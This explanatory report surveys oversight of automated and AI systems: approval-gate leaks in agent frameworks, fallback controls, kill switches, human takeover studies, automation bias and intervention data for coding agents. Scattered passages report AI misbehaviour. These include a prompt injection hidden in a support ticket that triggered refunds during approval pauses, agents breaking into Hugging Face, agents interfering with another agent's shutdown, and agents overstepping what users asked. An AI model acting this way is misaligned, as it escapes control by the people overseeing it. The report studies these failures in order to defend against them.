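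The most serious failure occurs when an agent takes several actions at once. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer's account, which needs a clerk's approval, and to email the customer that the account is gone. The framework runs the two actions in parallel, so the email goes out while the deletion waits for approval. If the clerk rejects the deletion, the customer has already received a false message.

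Khan found this problem, which he calls a sibling leak, in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. The other controls had faults too, some of them only in certain frameworks:

| Control | What a user would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing runs until a person decides | Parallel actions ran in all five frameworks with an approval gate |
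| Resume | The agent does not repeat finished work | Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions that came before the pause |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | In all six frameworks, some kinds of action still finished after the cancellation |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | Actions finished late in three frameworks, and CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete |

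LlamaIndex enforced its time limit. The OpenAI SDK rejected a time limit for a kind of tool it could not interrupt, so developers at least can't rely on a limit that doesn't work.

To find out when actions run while approval is still pending, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that the framework had scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step ran, nor did any of the 363 actions placed behind the approval gate. A developer can therefore prevent the problem by putting every dangerous action behind the gate on the same path. Answering faster would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework lets the operator answer.

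Khan then tested four language models in LangGraph on three tasks. The program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. Each model did 300 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |
| **Total** | **215 of 1,200** |

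The differences come from how often each model proposed the consequential action together with other actions. Whenever a model did so, the framework carried out the action before anyone could decide.

The total of 215, or 18%, is a poor guide to everyday use because Khan deliberately chose three tasks that tend to cause the problem. He also examined 431 turns from a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers. There, the models usually looked up information first and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches containing a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches.

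The problem is much more likely when a task itself calls for two consequential actions. Given tasks such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o proposed both actions at once in all 500 runs. A malicious message can also cause the problem. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, four models proposed the refund alongside other actions in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went through during the approval pause.

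GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may combine actions more or less often, which would change how often the leak occurs. The flaw itself, however, is in the frameworks. There is less evidence from real users. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures, such as a cancelled job that ran to completion, but none described an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding whether to approve another.

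### A gate outside the agent

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program outside the framework. A tool must get permission from SoundGate before doing anything that affects the outside world. SoundGate blocks an action if a person has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the same action has already gone through. It holds any remaining actions that need approval and releases the rest. The agent can keep reading and calculating in the meantime.

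When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no consequential action ran during a pause. To check whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work, he also tested it in 20 customer-service episodes in which every action received immediate approval. It released all 20 changes the agent submitted and typically added about a thousandth of a second to each.

These results depend on several conditions, the most demanding of which is that every tool with an outside effect must go through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect one, that tool can act without any check. Khan shows how the operating system can block a tool's network connections to everything except SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool causes a visible error. His methods work on Linux, and a tool that acts through shared files or memory needs further restrictions.

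Each action also needs a label that stays the same if the agent tries again. Otherwise, SoundGate would treat the second attempt as a different action. Approvals must come from the authorised person, since a stolen password would let someone else approve a payment. If SoundGate stops working, the tools must refuse to act, so an outage will delay the company's payments.

Khan proved mathematically that a model of SoundGate's decision rules has the intended properties. He then compared the real program with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. This testing does not prove that the program itself is free of errors.

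Even if all the conditions hold, SoundGate cannot recall a payment after releasing it. Actions with several stages need particular care. A card payment may first reserve the money and collect it later. If the clerk approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until somebody cancels the reservation. SoundGate also cannot improve the clerk's judgement. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command when they saw it, so a gate would have released it.

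Someone also has to decide what happens if the clerk never answers. SoundGate will hold an action indefinitely, but Khan tested a small add-on that rejects any action still waiting after a set time. For the Hartmann invoice, that would prevent a late approval from releasing the payment the next morning.

### When a driver does not take over

A payment can be held until a clerk approves it, but a car at motorway speed needs a fallback that starts without anyone's approval. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets out such a fallback for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake in place of the driver.

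When the system is about to reach its operating limits, it issues a **transition demand**, a warning that the driver must take over. The car continues to drive itself in the meantime. UNECE also requires the car to suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens, such as a film, as soon as the demand begins.

If the driver doesn't respond to the transition demand, the car begins a **minimal-risk manoeuvre**, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting, but can start immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

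The regulation originally applied up to 60 km/h. WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), a set of amendments from the UN body for vehicle rules, raised the limit to 130 km/h. The distances at the two speeds are very different:

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the ten seconds after the demand | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance while braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| **Total distance** | **202 m** | **524 m** |
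| **Total time** | **14 s** | **19 s** |

Ten seconds is therefore useful only if the system can drive safely for that long after it alerts the driver to take over. It may be able to do so when approaching a motorway exit marked on its map, but a sudden obstacle can leave less time. The car that was 240 metres from a barrier at 108 km/h would reach it in eight seconds, before the manoeuvre was due to start. For such cases, the regulation also requires the system to brake for an imminent collision without waiting for the driver.

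Stopping can also create a new danger, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle to traffic behind it. A car that can reach the hard shoulder has a better place to stop, and the 2022 amendments added rules for lane changes and the minimal-risk manoeuvre.

### A simple controller in reserve

A fallback can also be a second controller that takes over the task. In the **Simplex** design, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test complex new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. They now also use it for controllers based on machine learning, which may perform very well but are hard to prove safe.

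The simple controller does not need to do the same job as the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping the system safe or making it safe again, using methods simple enough for engineers to verify. For example, a learned controller might steer a warehouse robot quickly through a crowd, while the simple one can only brake.

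Copies of a learned system can share a design fault and fail together, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. This is why Simplex uses two different controllers instead of two copies of the same one.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall, and engineers have proved that the simple controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot then needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch once the wall is 2.2 metres away. For more complicated movements, the monitor calculates where the machine could go next and switches if the machine might reach a state the simple controller can't recover from.

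The limits of the proof also restrict the complex, learned controller. If the floor may be wet and the engineers can guarantee braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and the monitor must switch at 4.2 metres. The learned controller then has to hand over much earlier, even on a dry floor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this by preparing several simple controllers and working out, while the robot is running, which situations each can handle under current conditions. The paper reports that the robot stayed on a safe path even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

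A Simplex system still depends on the monitor having accurate information. If the sensors fail to detect a glass wall, the monitor will calculate that the robot has plenty of room and leave the learned controller in charge. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore applies the Simplex design to perception, combining simple, verifiable methods with learned ones to detect obstacles.

### When stopping is not the safe choice

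Unlike a warehouse robot, which can brake and stand still, an aircraft has to land somewhere. When a drone loses the connection to its pilot, it follows a procedure programmed before the flight. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, lists hovering, returning home and landing automatically as common choices. But a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery, one that flies straight home may hit a building, and one that lands where it is may come down on a road.

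Other people also have to know what a drone will do when it loses its connection, because a fallback they don't expect can cause an accident. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the MITRE Corporation, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers. A study for the FAA, the American aviation authority, recommended that controllers learn of a lost connection within two minutes, and that the drone make no turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. Those four minutes give controllers time to move other aircraft out of the drone's way. At 150 km/h, it covers 10 kilometres in that time.

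Perez describes similar problems in older machines. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, but the sudden halt can injure people riding it. A process plant must be shut down in the right order because turning off the cooling before the heat could cause an explosion. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it.

Stopping software abruptly can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database by deleting each batch from the old one and then writing it to the new one. If somebody shuts it down between the two steps, that batch is lost. It would be safer to let the agent finish the batch and then stop, or to design the job so that it deletes nothing until it has checked the new copy. A fixed delay before shutdown would be a bad solution, because an agent that is deleting the wrong records should stop at once.

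Designers have to choose a safe state for each stage of a task. A delivery robot, for example, can safely stop on a pavement but not in the middle of a road. Pausing an insulin pump briefly can protect a user whose glucose is falling, but a long interruption leaves them without the insulin they need.

### The dispute over a kill switch

A **kill switch** shuts down an AI system in an emergency. The idea gained support in the United States after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and politicians proposed requiring one for the most powerful systems. Supporters want a guaranteed way to stop a system because people may not understand what it is doing in time to choose a less drastic control. Shutting it down would limit the damage while they investigate. R "Ray" Wang of Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, told IT Brew that "you should be able to turn something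 off", but added that this isn't easy to do.

A model can be hard to shut down because there may be many copies of it. A developer can shut down the models on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but not a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal off switch to shutting down the internet worldwide and considers it "near impossible to implement today". He recommends that companies control their own agents and block outside ones from their systems.

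According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and blocked the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Blocking protected the company's own systems but could not shut down the agents. Only OpenAI could do that, and it first had to discover that the agents were its own.

Stopping a system may also disrupt other services that depend on it. If a hospital, a bank and a delivery company all use one model, a switch that stops a dangerous agent at the bank could also stop the hospital's scan-reading program. This is an argument for switches that can stop one customer or one agent at a time, and for keeping a way to do essential work without the model. Critics also ask whether the company that supplies the model or the one that uses it would have the authority to press the switch.

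A capable system might also interfere with the off switch. In a September 2026 study reported by the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, AI agents in controlled experiments sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown.

Perez argues that stopping a system requires a switch, evidence that the system should stop, and someone with the authority to act. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, such as the authority to act, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The percentages are rough because models classified the incidents and the data include only those that somebody chose to report, but they suggest that the lack of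 a technical switch matters most for systems that can act by themselves.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The critics' objections are strong against a single switch for every copy of every model, but much weaker against a requirement that each company be able to stop the agents it runs. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop wherever somebody can halt an agent, along with fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For the payment agent, this would mean the company can shut it down, the model's supplier can cut off its access, and the bank can block the account. If one of these fails or nobody is there to use it, the others can still prevent the next payment.

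## How quickly and how well do people take over?

A control is useful only if the operator uses it in time and handles what comes next. Researchers have measured this most often in driving. A typical participant sits in a driving simulator that steers itself, does something else for a while and then gets a request to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

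Some of the studies changed one condition and kept the rest the same, which shows what makes people faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s longer |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
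| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning* | 1.41 s shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang pointed out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than these averages, and that collisions come from the unusually slow responses.

### Urgent and unhurried takeovers

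Most experiments give people only a few seconds to take over, but many real takeovers are planned, such as when a car is about to leave a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no hazard ahead. They either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to drive. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Those who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

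Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. People took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds to do so, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Drivers evidently use some of the time they are given, so a driver who responds slowly to a relaxed request may have been able to respond faster. Drivers who respond quickly to an urgent request can also respond badly, because people under time pressure tend to brake or steer too hard.

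Eriksson and Stanton conclude that manufacturers should design for the whole range of response times. The slowest response in their experiment took so long that a car following UN Regulation No. 157 could already have stopped in its lane, even from 130 km/h.

### Touching the controls and driving well

These times also depend on what counts as taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for example with their hands back on the wheel. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly a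 reflex.

Neither definition shows whether the driver knows what is happening on the road. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) studied this with 30 people on public roads. They believed the car was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat was controlling it. Each participant received four requests to take over, and all of them did so within ten seconds, but it took 15 seconds for them to watch the road as much as they did in ordinary driving. After 72% of the requests, the driver first looked at the instrument panel, and about 5% of participants switched the automation off without having looked at the road.

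The request appeared on the instrument panel, which probably drew drivers' eyes there, so another design might have worked better. Still, the result shows that people can start driving before they fully understand what is around them. The timing condition assumes that drivers understand the situation before they act, but a driver who has just taken over may be doing both at once.

### Drivers who watched themselves crash

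In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars describe three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The car steered and controlled its speed very reliably, but the driver had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Despite instructions about the system's limits and reminders to watch the road, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

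The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the recordings of the 76 drivers and found that those who had to keep their hands on the wheel started steering no earlier than the others. All but one driver looked surprised, which suggests that nearly everyone had noticed the object. Every driver who crashed had reported high trust in the automation, and in interviews afterwards they said they had expected the car to deal with the object.

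The participants were Volvo employees on a test track and the stationary car was inflatable, so they may have trusted the system more, or feared a crash less, than the public would on a real road. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Still, the study gives strong reason not to judge a supervisor's readiness by where they are looking. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined 54 of the same drivers and linked crashing to three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive, so a car might be able to identify in advance some of the drivers who would crash.

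### What people lose when they only watch

**Situation awareness** is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects it. Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer program, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions to the program had perceived about as much of the information as the others, but they understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

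People whose only job is to monitor a system also stop paying attention, as Bainbridge warned. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

Rare faults are harder to spot even when the person keeps looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Supervisors may therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system improves and makes fewer of them.

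Skills fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Most could still handle the aircraft and read its instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

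### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The following account comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers received conflicting speeds. The autopilot disconnected, and soon the automatic control of engine power did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. When the pilots had to take over, the aircraft was still in level flight and its engines were working.

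One co-pilot announced almost immediately that he had the controls. The crew soon realised they had lost their speed readings, but did not carry out the procedure for this, which relies on holding a known nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down, and stalled within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting.

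A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings recovered after about a minute, but by then the aircraft had stalled. To recover, the crew had to lower the nose, which the pilot rarely did. The warning also became misleading. At very low speeds, the computers rejected the measurements it depended on, so it stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, which wrongly suggested that lowering the nose was a mistake.

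The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board. The crew had taken the controls quickly, but reaction time alone does not measure how well they handled the failure.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It also pointed to surprise and confusing cockpit signals. One accident cannot show how much each factor contributed. Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude and kept control, so a takeover like this is difficult but possible.

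### Automation bias

A radiologist or loan officer who uses an AI system may have to notice that it is wrong and overrule it. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it.

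Automation bias is one reason adding a person to a good AI system can make the results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That second gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear difference.

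Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know the task better than the AI are also better at judging when to ignore the AI's answer.

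This makes it hard to justify human review on accuracy alone once a system outperforms its reviewers. But most of these experiments counted every mistake equally. If a reviewer wrongly changes ten harmless outputs and stops one that would have killed a patient, average accuracy falls but the review is still worthwhile. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

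### Reviewing what AI agents do

One person may have to check hundreds of actions by an AI agent. The largest study of this so far is the Anthropic experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and more of them as the session went on. Other studies have looked at how people check an agent's finished work and at different ways of asking for permission.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and sometimes had a defect that the tests did not catch. Participants readily found the defects that made the tests fail, but they often missed the others and were very confident when they did.

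Many of them ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. Counting clicks or time spent on the page can therefore overstate how effective oversight is. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person said that an invented reference had "snapped me out of it", and others described checking more carefully only after something had visibly gone wrong.

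In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something.

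Protection was weakest when people set their own rules. The published figures imply that this group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% when people approved each action and 54% when the model reviewed them. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but setting them up also took time, so they did not reliably save time overall.

How people used the rules mostly explains this result. They chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133. The study compares three complete designs, so it cannot show why people with their own rules approved more. Even the people who checked every action let through about 40% of the unwanted ones.

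Each extra request can also make people worse at handling the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can therefore make a system less safe. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. One program pauses 20 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer rejects 75% of those eight, or six. Another program pauses 400 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, but the tired reviewer rejects only 30% of the ten, or three. Seven dangerous actions go ahead under the second program, compared with four under the first. In practice, the best number of requests depends on how fast the reviewer tires.

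Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems with agents and files it examined. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request had not given the user enough information to judge it. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

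### Which remedies work

Some of the best evidence is for earlier warnings. Pipkorn repeated the Volvo experiment with a car that asked the driver to take over before the object came into view, either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have hit it. Nobody crashed. Drivers who had 18 seconds often started braking before they could see the object. The request gave drivers time to prepare and made clear that the car would not handle the problem, which the drivers who crashed in the original experiment had misunderstood.

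However, a car can only warn the driver that early if it can predict the danger. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, but hardly for a garbage bag hidden behind a truck. Liang and colleagues also conclude that extra warning time improves takeovers only up to a point, after which drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

Practice makes people take over faster, by a second on average in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. But the second takeover usually came shortly after the first, often in the same session, so this is weak evidence about someone who practised last year. The result also covers only speed, and the crew of Air France 447 reacted quickly enough but did not work out what was wrong. Their case suggests that operators should also practise diagnosis, using failures that are hard to identify.

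Rotation is still mostly a proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and to stop them from leaving the thinking to an AI agent after long exposure to it. The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 requests makes shorter sessions look sensible, but the experiment did not test whether a break would restore their attention.

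The same paper recommends planting known errors in an agent's output. This measures how many errors reviewers notice and may also help them notice more. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told them after each image whether they had been right. When targets became rare again, people missed fewer of them. They had become more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one, so an organisation that copies this method should expect more false alarms.

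Explanations have helped less than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between human-AI combinations with explanations and those without. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can therefore be worse than none for a supervisor who is supposed to catch mistakes.

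*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people think before they saw an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did. The designs it tested required people to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that chooses its review screen based on users' preferences may well choose a less effective one.

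Better displays should at least show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. It looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so the user would need to know which files it will change. Clear wording is not enough, since Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions and still approved many actions they had not asked for. The visible test failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment worked much better, because people could see that something was wrong without having to find out for themselves.

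Reminders to pay attention mainly make people appear more attentive. More than a quarter of the Volvo drivers crashed even though they kept their eyes on the road.

### What short experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger, and most simulators do not reproduce the forces that drivers feel when braking or turning. Even so, simulator studies may understate how well people take over. In Pipkorn's research on a test track and public roads, drivers coped better after automated driving than simulator studies had suggested, although they also had earlier warnings.

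Participants in an experiment usually suspect that something will happen. They have often just had the system explained to them, and they may face several failures in an hour. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were unwanted. If the results from the searches for rare objects apply here, someone whose agent goes wrong once in a thousand actions will probably miss a larger share of its errors than those participants did. The Volvo drivers became dangerously confident after only half an hour of good performance, and no experiment has established the effect of six months of it.

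Evidence on longer periods has to come from real workplaces. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign clinics or patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, the doctors lost part of their skill within months, even though they still did some examinations without it.

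## How often do people intervene in systems now in use?

Driving experiments usually last about an hour, but companies have records of people supervising real systems for months. These records show how often people intervene, but rarely whether they should have. Companies count in different units, such as turns, chats, miles or hours, so it is often hard to compare rates between systems.

### Anthropic's count for Claude Code

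Coding agents have the most detailed records because the software logs every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when Claude begins to work on a message and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

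| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action had automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The two changes are consistent because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting it, and so seldom needs to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to intervene. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it rather than approving its actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening.

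Anthropic notes that interruptions may also have risen for other reasons, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on the agent before reaching 750 sessions, the point at which automatic approval passed 40%.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often on harder tasks. On the most complex goals, it did so in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to request things like passwords (12%) and to ask for approval (11%).

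In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, people had enough help to continue alone. Because people mostly interrupted for reasons other than danger, an interruption is weak evidence that the agent was about to cause harm.

### How far to trust the figures

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers do not read the conversations. They write a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researchers see only the grouped results. Claude therefore judged how complex each goal was and why each stop happened. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research* (2026) that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category and that such errors are hard to catch.

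The study also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Where Anthropic could check these judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. It sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

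Anthropic, which sells the agent, uses the results to argue that laws should not require people to approve every action. It may well be right, given how many dangerous commands its paid testers approved, but this study measured how often people stepped in, not how much harm they prevented. The study also predates Anthropic's decision to make automatic review the default, so users may now behave differently.

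Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than a drop in interventions alone because it includes a measure of results. However, Claude judged its own success, and the users worked for the company that makes it.

### Cursor's automatic review

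Cursor, a competing coding tool, also has an automatic reviewer. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, actions on an approved list run immediately, and others run in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, when possible. A classifier reviews the rest.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the Auto-review classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. As with Anthropic's classifier, a blocked agent can often find a safer way to continue, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

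The 40% and 7% figures don't show a fall, because one counts actions and the other counts chats. Cursor's figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's either, because Cursor counts an interruption when the program stops to involve the user, while Anthropic counts one when the user stops the program. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per chat. If users interrupted 5% of turns at random, 64% of chats with 20 turns would contain at least one interruption.

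Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but they do not say how many dangerous actions it let through. Without that number, readers can tell from the 7% figure that the tool is convenient but cannot judge whether it is safe.

### Independent data on coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This range is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

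Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues note is much less than Anthropic reported. The developers may have given Claude easier tasks. The studies may also have counted clarifications differently. The example in *SWE-chat* uses Claude Code's question tool, so a question in an ordinary reply might not count.

Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of turns, and they interrupted it in about 5%. In total, they objected in about half of all turns, so counting only interruptions would greatly understate how often people intervene.

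Some of those corrections probably just reflect how people give instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, reports that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they go. The 46% is also approximate, because an AI model did the labelling in *SWE-chat*.

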